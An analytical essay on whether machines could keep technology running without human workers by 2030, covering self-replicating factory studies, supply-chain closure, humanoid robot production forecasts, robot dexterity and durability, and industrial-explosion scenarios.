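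*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team aimed for a factory that would supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily all its own information. People on Earth could have controlled the robots by radio. Such a factory would copy itself but would not maintain itself without humans, since people would still be operating the robots. AI has probably made information the easiest of these gaps to close, though in 1980 it might have looked the hardest.

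### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Suppose engineers list the parts a factory can't make and add machines to make them. The new machines contain parts of their own, some of which the factory can't make either. If each kind of part on the list adds on average $r$ new kinds, a list that starts with $P$ kinds ends with

$$P(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{P}{1-r}.$$

A list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if $r$ is 0.5, and to 100,000 if $r$ is 0.99. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy shows that a finite list is possible, because its machines and workers already make every machine in it. But nobody knows how small a closed economy could be, as Freitas and Gilbreath say.

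Raw materials show the same pattern. The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of each element. If an element makes up a fraction $O$ of the finished machines and a fraction $I$ of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction $E$ of what is there, each kilogram of machine requires

$$R = \frac{O}{E\,I} \text{ kilograms of soil.}$$

Lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron, and the team assumed 93 per cent recovery. If a machine were half iron, supplying that iron would take about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If the machine were 1 per cent copper, supplying the copper would take about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, more than 180 times as much as the iron.

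The team reached 90 per cent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Complete closure required 2,984 kilograms for a factory using the 84 elements that US industry used, but only 45 kilograms for a design restricted to 18 elements. The designers reduced the amount by avoiding rare materials, choosing substitutes such as aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt. On Earth, miners can dig where an element is already concentrated, so they process far less rock. But the deposits lie on different continents, so a machine economy would also need ships, railways and ports.

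Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had stopped at 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers called the missing 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", because a factory would need them only in small amounts but couldn't do without them. They were typically microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Importing them makes sense for a lunar base because they are light, but the base would still not be independent, since the imports grow with the factory. At 96 per cent closure, 512 factories that each made a 100-tonne copy every year would need 2,048 tonnes of vitamin parts a year.

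These parts are hard to make because they require extreme precision and long chains of specialised equipment. The balls in a good precision bearing are round to within about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and factories grind and polish them on machines whose spindles turn on precision bearings. Chips depend on an even longer chain, which begins with quartz mines. Freitas and Merkle report that the lunar design allowed 7 tonnes for a chip plant. That may have been reasonable for the chips of 1980, which had tens of thousands of transistors, but an advanced AI chip has more than a hundred billion. One of the lithography machines that print its finest patterns weighs more than the whole lunar seed.

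A machine economy could run its pumps and motors with much cruder chips. This is the best argument that full closure might be easier than today's supply chains suggest, since machines that only had to maintain themselves wouldn't need the best version of everything. But today's AI models need advanced chips, or far greater numbers of crude ones and the electricity to run them. An AI that switched to simpler hardware would lose much of its speed, and perhaps its ability to run the economy.

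The NASA team thought fully automatic self-reproduction on Earth would almost certainly come in the long run, but called removing all people from industry in the near term "highly unlikely". It predicted that some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected, and that for a long time it would be cheaper to have people do them. More than forty years later, its near-term forecast has been largely accurate.

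### A printer that prints part of itself

The best-known attempt to build a self-copying machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started developing in 2004. It melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Bowyer's team rejected printing methods that need lasers or inkjet heads, because a printer was unlikely ever to make its own. The first "child" machine, built with plastic parts that its parent had printed, finished a part for a "grandchild" on 29 May 2008.

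The share of its own parts that RepRap can make depends on which parts are counted. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a printer designed to copy as much of itself as possible. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the machine made 48 per cent of its parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13 per cent including them. The RepRap project's website has used a figure of 70 per cent. None of these figures includes assembly, which people do by hand. The printer also needs motors, electronics and steel rods from elsewhere. The project planned for later versions to make their own circuits, but not the chips in them.

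Bowyer intended the printer to depend on people. He compared it to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. People would assemble new printers and use them to make useful objects. Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. But owners soon lost interest in making more. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that very few owners printed other printers, because a mass-produced machine cost much less.

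This is a bad sign for compact machines that make everything they need, because specialised factories can nearly always make each part better and more cheaply. It matters less for the economy as a whole. Almost no animal or plant could survive alone either, but life on Earth collectively gets by on sunlight and minerals. Self-maintaining technology could likewise consist of thousands of specialised factories that supply one another. *Ascended Economy?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the simplest possible case, in which one company uses steel to make mining robots, another uses mining robots to make steel, and the two trade with each other without human customers. The writer adds that the real economy is vastly more complex and that he can't tell whether a complete loop of this kind could form.

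Jones and colleagues describe a robot from 2003 that, unlike RepRap, could assemble a copy of itself. It took 135 seconds, but it used a few ready-made subsystems that it couldn't make, whereas RepRap makes some of its own parts. The NASA team's milestones require a machine to copy itself first from finished parts, then from simple stock such as bars and sheets, and finally from raw materials. Jones and colleagues knew of no artificial machine that had reached the last stage unaided. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, said that fully self-reproducing devices were "not in the cards so far" and that computer viruses were the only artificial things that reproduced. Such viruses copy only information, on computers that people build and power.

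### How automated are the best sites now?

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s Japanese study of a plant where 10 people would replace about 750. They also report that FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, planned a factory where robots would build robots under about 100 human supervisors. FANUC has since run production for up to 30 days at a time with nobody on the floor. People still maintain the equipment, introduce new product designs and deal with faults that stop a line. FANUC's factories also depend on other companies for chips, raw metal and the precision gears in many robot joints. At a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands, 128 robots assembled the razors and nine people checked their quality.

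Chip fabs have automated more of the moving and processing of materials, but technicians still have to clean, repair and recheck the machines. Equipment makers are starting to automate this work. In December 2024 the American company Lam Research introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that does some precise maintenance jobs inside Lam's chip-making machines. A technician still takes the robot to the machine and operates it.

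In the Pilbara in Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and drills, and driverless trains take the ore to port. Controllers supervise much of this from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. At the mines, people still operate many of the diggers, load explosives into blast holes, change tyres and repair engines. Electric trucks can remove the job of refuelling. In 2025 the Yimin coal mine in northern China began using 100 driverless electric trucks that swap batteries at automatic stations, but crews still have to maintain the trucks and the stations.

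A robotaxi drives itself, but workers at a depot clean the cabin, plug in the charger, wipe or replace sensors and repair damage. Other staff give guidance when the software can't handle a situation, and tow-truck drivers collect cars that break down. Waymo, the largest American operator, has paid people to shut doors that passengers left open, because the car can't drive off with a door ajar. A motor could do this job, and some vehicles already have one. Many of the remaining human jobs are also easy to automate one at a time, but they are numerous and different from one another.

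In all four cases, machines have taken over the repetitive main task, and people handle upkeep and exceptions. A site can't run indefinitely unless that remaining work gets done. But companies keep workers whenever that is cheaper than automation, so machines could do more of the work than current staffing suggests. A mine that had to run without people, whatever the cost, could probably automate considerably more than Rio Tinto has. It would still need trucks, tyres and explosives from suppliers that also operated without people.

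### A thousand necessary tasks

Even if every site is highly automated, the whole system may be far from able to maintain itself. Suppose technology depends on $n$ necessary tasks, and machines can do each with probability $p$. If the tasks are independent, the probability that machines can do them all is $p^n$.

| Chance of covering each task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
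| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose machines must do 1,000 tasks and have an independent 99 per cent chance of being able to do each one. You should then expect about 10 tasks they can't do, and the chance that they can do them all is about 0.004 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per task, you should expect one they can't do, and the chance that they can do them all is about 37 per cent. That chance reaches 50 per cent at about 99.93 per cent per task. The real number of tasks is unknown, but 1,000 is probably low for an economy that includes mines, chemical plants, chip factories, power grids and the factories that equip them.

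These percentages rest on strong assumptions, including that no task has a substitute. If each task could be done in two independent ways, each with a 99 per cent chance of working, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases. The chance of covering all 1,000 tasks would then rise from 0.004 to 90 per cent. Substitutes are common in practice. Solar panels can replace a coal plant that needs constant attention, and the lunar designers replaced copper with aluminium. Stockpiles also help, but only for a while.

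The assumption that tasks are independent matters even more. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers develop a very capable general-purpose robot. If they do, machines have a 99.99 per cent chance of covering each task; if they don't, the chance is 98 per cent. The average for a single task is still about 99 per cent, but the chance of covering all 1,000 is now about 45 per cent. This is over ten thousand times higher than in the independent case, because success in one task tends to go with success in the others. The number of tasks is therefore a strong reason to doubt that special-purpose machines will close the gaps one by one, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a single technology could close most of them together.

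### One machine for many gaps

People who expect rapid automation have such a technology in mind. Humans now cover every task in the economy with the same kind of body and brain, which can learn to wire a house, change a tyre or clean a vacuum chamber. The NASA team described humans as the most compact and efficient general-purpose self-replicating systems known. A robot with similar hands, controlled by an AI that could learn from manuals, videos and practice, would need new instructions for each job but not a new design. Von Neumann's constructor works the same way, as it can make many things because it can follow many descriptions.

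General-purpose robots wouldn't have to do everything, either. A passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the ability to construct anything "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. A machine economy could likewise drop every product that only people want, such as food and razors, and keep only the industries its machines depend on, which would shorten the list of tasks, perhaps a great deal.

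Given this reply, the length of the list alone isn't enough to show that self-maintaining technology is impossible or even distant. But industries that rely on the same robots also share the robots' weaknesses. If all the robots have a poor sense of touch, they will fail at thousands of delicate repairs at once, and if their joints wear out early, every industry will run short of labour at the same time. The robots also add to the list, since they need motors, gears, batteries, sensors and chips, including many of the vitamin parts that the NASA team found hardest to make. They can't close the gaps until they can also maintain their own numbers.

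For the period before 2030, the argument therefore depends less on the number of tasks than on how soon robots can do most of them and how many robots factories can build by then. Laboratory prototypes would not be enough, because robots would have to be on site to do jobs such as changing a pump in a Taiwanese fab or a truck tyre in the Pilbara.

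## Could there be enough capable robots before 2030?

The most careful estimate of how quickly factories could build general-purpose robots comes from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. They estimate how quickly production could catch up with demand if humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand became almost unlimited. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots.

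### Growth from a tiny base

Denain and Rivière began with what factories already make and how fast output grew between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

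If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million robots in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

One estimate of how much a surge in demand can speed up production comes from wartime manufacturing. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Suppose humanoid robot output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is then doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. A wartime surge would raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold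 a year. By the end of 2030, factories would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

### Factories and gearboxes

History doesn't show which parts would run out, so Denain and Rivière also made a bottom-up estimate, starting with the factories. In China, a company in a hurry can build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an old car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require resources that are large but ordinary for the car industry: about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, perhaps 40,000 people to build them, and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

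Gearboxes are a tighter limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so robot makers put a precision gearbox, called a reducer, between the motor and the joint. This lets a small motor lift a heavy leg. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as hips, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so current output of each type is enough for 500,000 robots a year. That assumes every reducer goes into a humanoid, but makers of industrial arms want them too. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

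Reducer makers can expand production. They don't need clean rooms, and they work to tolerances of micrometres, while chip makers work to nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

If the surge came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable" and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands. These figures deserve more weight than the wartime ones because American car plants could switch to making tanks and aircraft, but no industry has millions of precision gearboxes to spare.

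### Did 2026 keep up?

DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* put the previous year's total at 16,000, so reaching 54,000 would mean output has been doubling in just under seven months.

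Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. But they all show steep growth, and Denain and Rivière's assumption of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 looks reasonable. Output would have to double only every ten months from the third quarter's annual rate of 64,000 to reach that level.

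Market forecasts for 2030 are well below what Denain and Rivière think achievable, because forecasters are predicting ordinary demand, not a surge. In April the research firm IDC expected about 510,000 humanoid robots to be shipped in 2030, according to its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). By September it had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, as IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports.

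Elon Musk is far more optimistic. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California this autumn, and that Musk told investors in October it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That rate is about a million a year from one company, which is five times the world output that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027 and twice what today's reducer makers could supply. If Tesla reached it on that schedule, the estimates below would be much too low, but Musk has a poor record of meeting his dates.

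### The stock at the start of 2030

A rate reached at the end of 2030 is a year too late for the question here. What matters is how many robots exist by 31 December 2029. Let $R_0$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ be the annual rates of production at the end of 2027, 2029 and 2030. If output grows smoothly, the number of robots built in 2028 and 2029 is

$$\frac{R_2 - R_0}{g}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad g = \tfrac13 \ln\frac{R_3}{R_0}.$$

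If production grows from 200,000 robots a year at the start of 2028 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, $g$ is 0.90 and the rate at the end of 2029 is 1.2 million a year. Factories would then build 1.1 million robots in 2028 and 2029. If the final rate is 10 million a year, they would build 1.9 million. Adding about 200,000 robots from before 2028 gives a total of 1.3 to 2.1 million at the end of 2029. More than tripling the final rate raises this total by only about 60 per cent, because most of the extra robots are built in 2030.

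The timing of the surge makes a bigger difference.

| Course of production | Stock if the rate reaches 3 million a year | Stock if it reaches 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surge at the end of 2027, smooth growth | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
| Surge at the end of 2027, but output stays at 200,000 a year through 2028 | 0.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Surge at the end of 2026, same rate reached a year earlier | 2.5 million | 6.2 million |

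Smooth growth is too optimistic an assumption if companies spend most of 2028 building factories. The second row is probably too pessimistic, since existing plants would keep expanding in the meantime. Steady growth to IDC's 750,000 a year in 2030 would produce a stock of roughly 0.8 million without any surge. The third row assumes the surge is starting now, and its top figure requires output to grow fivefold every year, faster than in any of the wartime cases. DIGITIMES attributes this year's third-quarter growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues, so there is little sign of a rush to put humanoids into mines and power stations.

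The robots would also have to be in the right countries. In July the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though makers can still sell models it has already approved. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that if the rule lasts, US humanoid shipments in 2030 could be 58 per cent lower than without it. American makers depend on China for motors, actuators and batteries. Building an American supply of motors would take longer than lifting the rule, and IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach large-scale mass production until the end of 2028.

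### From robots to workers

A robot doesn't sleep, so each one might replace more than one person. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, one of the few humanoids with paying customers. According to the research firm Sacra, Digit runs for two to three hours on a charge in heavy use and up to eight on lighter tasks. A robot that works for two and a half hours and then charges for one would work about 17 hours a day, or 6,200 a year. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. If the robot is out of service 15 per cent of the time and works at 70 per cent of human speed, it would do the work of about two people. At that rate, 1.3 to 2.1 million robots would do the work of roughly 2.6 to 4.2 million people.

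The robots' exact speed is a guess, but it is right to assume they are slower than humans. In August, BMW's head of logistics said the company's humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

On these figures, there could be enough robots to replace the roughly 2.5 million workers whose labour in four main sectors goes into AI, but far too few to replace the tens of millions in Cotra's guess. AI could do some of those jobs without a body, which reduces the number of robots needed. But the work is scattered across mines, substations and data centres, which increases the number. A robot at a remote substation that needs two hours of attention a week would stand idle the rest of the time unless it travelled between sites. The comparison also assumes that every humanoid robot on Earth works in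 the industries that keep AI running, with none in warehouses, shops or homes.

Other types of robot would help. At the 2025 rate, factories will make another 1.7 million robotic arms in three years. Most will do one job in one place, with a person nearby, but a company can mount arms on a wheeled base. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and its product chief has said it's "not clear" that legs are useful in a factory. Leaving out legs saves planetary reducers, but the limit on cycloidal reducers would remain because elbows commonly use them. Quadrupeds already patrol and inspect industrial sites, and Denain and Rivière's central estimate is that factories could be making 8 to 15 million of them a year by the end of 2030. A quadruped with a camera can find a leaking valve, but it needs an arm to replace the valve.

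Physical limits don't rule out a workforce of about the right size by 2030, at least if the lower headcount is enough and there is an early surge. The answer then depends on whether the robots can do the work.

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Humanoids can walk, dance and pick up boxes, but they can't do most manual jobs. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra leans towards blaming "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies". She points to self-driving cars, which software held back for years after the cars themselves were good enough. On this view, better AI would make existing robots useful almost as soon as someone installed it.

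Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, disagrees. According to Clara Collier's summary for Cotra and Lee, he argues that human touch is so rich that engineers don't even have the sensors to record it. If so, even a very clever AI would have no good data from which to learn dexterity. Lee agrees that the hand is difficult to match, given its many touch sensors and precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

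Collier raised the counterargument that a robot doesn't have to feel things the way people do. A self-driving car makes up for weaker vision with radar and lidar, and a robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared. Denain and Rivière add that software has often made up for poor hardware. For instance, the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

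The best recent evidence mostly supports Cotra. In September the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never seen. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they succeeded in 56 per cent of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent. Better training data therefore raised the success rate about sixfold, which could hardly have happened if the robots' hands had been the main obstacle. But these chores don't require a delicate sense of touch, so the test does not address Brooks's argument about finer work.

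A 56 per cent success rate is also far from useful. A job with five steps of that difficulty would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Retrying helps when failure does no harm, and at least one of two independent attempts at a step would succeed 81 per cent of the time. A robot can try again with a towel, but it may not get a second attempt after dropping a wafer or connecting a power cable wrongly.

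Narrower training gives much better results. The Chinese company Aitu reports that its robots separate pieces of fabric with 97 per cent success (王, 2026, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*). Fabric is soft and slippery, so this is some evidence against Brooks. But the figure covers one category of product and one type of cloth, and a maintenance robot would meet something new every day.

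The number of capable robots also depends on who is right. If brains are the problem, a software update in 2029 could make every humanoid already built more capable, and the whole stock of 1.3 to 2.1 million would count. If hands are the problem, only robots built after a redesign would count, which leaves 0.8 to 1.5 million even if good hands reached every production line by the start of 2029. Better hands also need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers follow, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The same supply of reducers would then make only a third as many robots. It would therefore be hard to solve Brooks's problem and also reach Denain and Rivière's high estimates.

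Lee suggests that people could redesign machines to suit clumsy robots, with bigger knobs for example, so that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs. That would work well for new data centres, but it would be slow for the world's existing mines, pipelines and power stations, which someone would have to refit first.

### Wear, repair and price

Lee's other objection is about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

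The number of replacement parts a robot fleet needs depends heavily on how durable the robots are. If 2 million humanoids each wore out one joint a week, and every repair used one reducer, the fleet would need 104 million reducers a year, about six times the world's present output of about 17 million. If each robot instead lasted five years with little repair, replacing the fleet would take 400,000 new robots a year, and today's reducer makers could just about supply enough reducers for them.

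Agility assumes in a stock-market filing that its Digit robot will last five years, according to Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026). Nobody can check this yet, because Digit has been in commercial use for less than three years. By September the robots had logged 65,000 operating hours at nine sites, about as much as 36 full-time employees work in a year. That is enough to show that a humanoid can do a simple job, but not how often its joints fail in its fourth year. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from building a prototype or mass-producing it, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

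The price is less of an obstacle than Lee's million dollars. IDC counted about 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and revenue averaged about $29,600 per robot, although many were small models for shows and classrooms. Two million robots at that price would cost about $60 billion. Digit is a better guide to the price of working robots. It costs about $200,000 plus $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $8,500 a month to rent. The investment firm Dynamo calculates that a rented Digit matches the cost of warehouse labour at about 330 hours a month, roughly two human shifts, so an employer who only needs a day shift still saves money by hiring a person. That comparison would be irrelevant in a technology sector without people, but until then it determines how many robots companies buy and how much practice the robots get.

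Starship's delivery robots show how long working robots can take to spread. When Lee wrote about them six years ago, these wheeled boxes already worked well, carrying lunch at four miles an hour, and needed no breakthrough. They still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin margins slowed them down. He thinks that going from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. That is a much larger fleet than the few million discussed here, and humanoid shipments have grown faster than the Starship example would suggest, but his doubt about repairs has more support.

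### What humanoids do for a living

Few of the robots shipped so far are used for practical work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that manufacturing took 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Entertainment, research and the collection of training data took more than 60 per cent. IDC put about 30 per cent of shipments in real-world work, up from 16 per cent in 2025. A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, classed over 70 per cent as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms may define the categories differently, since renting out a dancing robot is both entertainment and a commercial use.

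The jobs are simple and consist of moving objects from one place to another. Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which Sellers points out is a small volume for a large distribution centre. At sites of the parts maker Schaeffler, it moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98 per cent accuracy, which would leave about 500 for somebody to sort out. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's South Carolina plant over 11 months, before Figure retired that model. None of these jobs involves repair, which is the work that technology most needs people for.

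Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. He is probably right about car factories, but a general-purpose robot would be worth its price if it could do the irregular jobs that simpler machines can't.

Customers and makers are planning for gradual growth. GXO may take up to 1,000 humanoids from the American company Apptronik over four years if trials go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility plans to deploy about 800 Digits in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. AgiBot already makes more than that in a year, and companies have reason to be cautious in a stock-market filing. Still, these plans come from people who know what the robots can do,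 and the numbers are hundreds of times smaller than a fleet of 2 million.

For the surge to start at the end of 2027, someone would by then have to be selling a robot that can do most manual jobs. Tesla expects to begin selling Optimus to other companies at about that time, starting with repetitive or dangerous industrial work. The research firm Gartner predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in full production use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. If Gartner is right, the surge could hardly begin before 2029. Factories take six months or more to build even in China, so a surge starting then would add few robots before 2030.

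## Could much smarter AI make technology self-maintaining before 2030?

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion of robot production. Their estimates would no longer apply if AI surpassed human intelligence in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it might. Companies could then use millions of superhuman AIs to work on the problems that limit robots, such as clumsy hands, scarce gearboxes and slow construction. This is the best argument against the claim that technology will still need people at the end of 2029.

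Much of the time it takes to make things is spent thinking. Engineers can spend weeks finding out why a machine has drifted, and robot makers build several prototypes because they can't tell in advance which design will work. Smarter AI could greatly reduce these delays, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and ships to cross the Pacific. Özkural (2014) made an early version of this objection in *Godseed*, arguing that experiments and manufacturing "form a serious bottleneck" and would slow progress considerably after 2030, but he didn't estimate by how much.

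If a fraction $f$ of a project's time goes to physical work that thinking can't shorten, even instant thought can speed up the project by at most a factor of $1/f$. Todd guesses in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that superintelligence could expand robot production 2 to 10 times as fast as industries have expanded in the past. If instant thought alone produced that gain, physical work would account for between a tenth and a half of the original time. But Todd also assumes that robots would build factories around the clock, and nobody has measured either effect.

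### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, describes how AI could transform physical production. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at a rising rate. Forethought expects it to happen in three stages.

It begins with AI directing human labour. Workers carry phones or wear cameras, and an AI watches what they do, gives them instructions and reorganises the factory around them. Forethought guesses that better instructions would double workers' productivity, better management would triple output, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

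That looks too high for the first year or two. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. Former office workers would also need tools and machines that someone has to make. Still, even a doubling would shorten construction, and this stage could start quickly because it needs no new robots. Technology would not yet be self-maintaining, since people would still do the physical work.

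In the next stage, robots replace the workers, including those who make robots. Forethought expects that a whole set of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself. Some factories would make parts for the machines that make parts for others, much as the NASA team's lunar factory would have done.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from tiny components. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought therefore thinks robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

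It predicts that all this will start later than the software loop, in which AI improves AI. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work and happens entirely on computers, which record much of it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) points out that robots need data on touch, movement and their surroundings, which is slow and expensive to collect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also discusses an industrial explosion that follows explosions in AI and in technology.

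The loop would also run more slowly once it started. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it's trained, but it would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

### How fast could robots double?

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that the doubling time could fall to about a year, even with today's machines, once robots do all the physical work and there is plenty of AI to run them. Two calculations support this estimate.

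One estimate uses the output of existing factories. The value American manufacturers add each year is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot working day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would earn its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require new factories within weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one to two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because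 AI would do the design and management that robot makers now pay people to do. Six people is a generous assumption. If a robot did the work of only two, as today's charging times and speeds suggest, it would need 15 months to earn its price, even before the delay for new factories.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of about a year in its main text, but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. In the online discussion, one of its writers acknowledged that the estimate assumes people put all output into making more machines. They now reinvest only about 20 per cent, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

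The estimate is also too cautious because it assumes plenty of AI as good as top human experts, but nothing stronger. Some participants in the discussion thought this assumption badly underrated superintelligence. One suggested that Forethought's explosion might be two to four times slower than the one in AI 2027. If Forethought's first doubling takes a year, AI 2027's would then take three to six months.

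Other participants thought energy and materials would limit growth. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry that relied entirely on its own solar panels could not double faster than that with present technology. A wind turbine takes about half a year. New mines usually take more than a decade to explore and assess, and then more than four years to plan and build. These are good reasons to doubt that robot industry could keep doubling every few months. They matter less for self-maintenance, because machines that only had to replace their losses could use existing mines and power stations for years.

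### From 200,000 robots to 20 million

If production grows as Denain and Rivière assume, there will be about 200,000 humanoids at the end of 2027. Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI might call for about 20 million robots. To get from one number to the other by the end of 2029, the stock would have to grow a hundredfold in 24 months. That takes

$$\log_2\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000} \approx 6.6 \text{ doublings},$$

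or one every 3.6 months. Even in China, a company in a hurry needs six to nine months to build a robot factory. Ordinary forecasts are much slower still. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, as Fortune (2026) reports, which means that annual shipments double about every 13 months.

The required pace depends on how many robots the work needs and when the surge begins. The table assumes that each robot does the work of two people, and that there would be about 500,000 robots at the end of 2028 without a surge.

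| Robots needed | People they could replace | Doubling time from the end of 2027 | Doubling time from the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 9.1 months | 9.1 months |
| 5 million | 10 million | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 million | 20 million | 4.3 months | 2.8 months |
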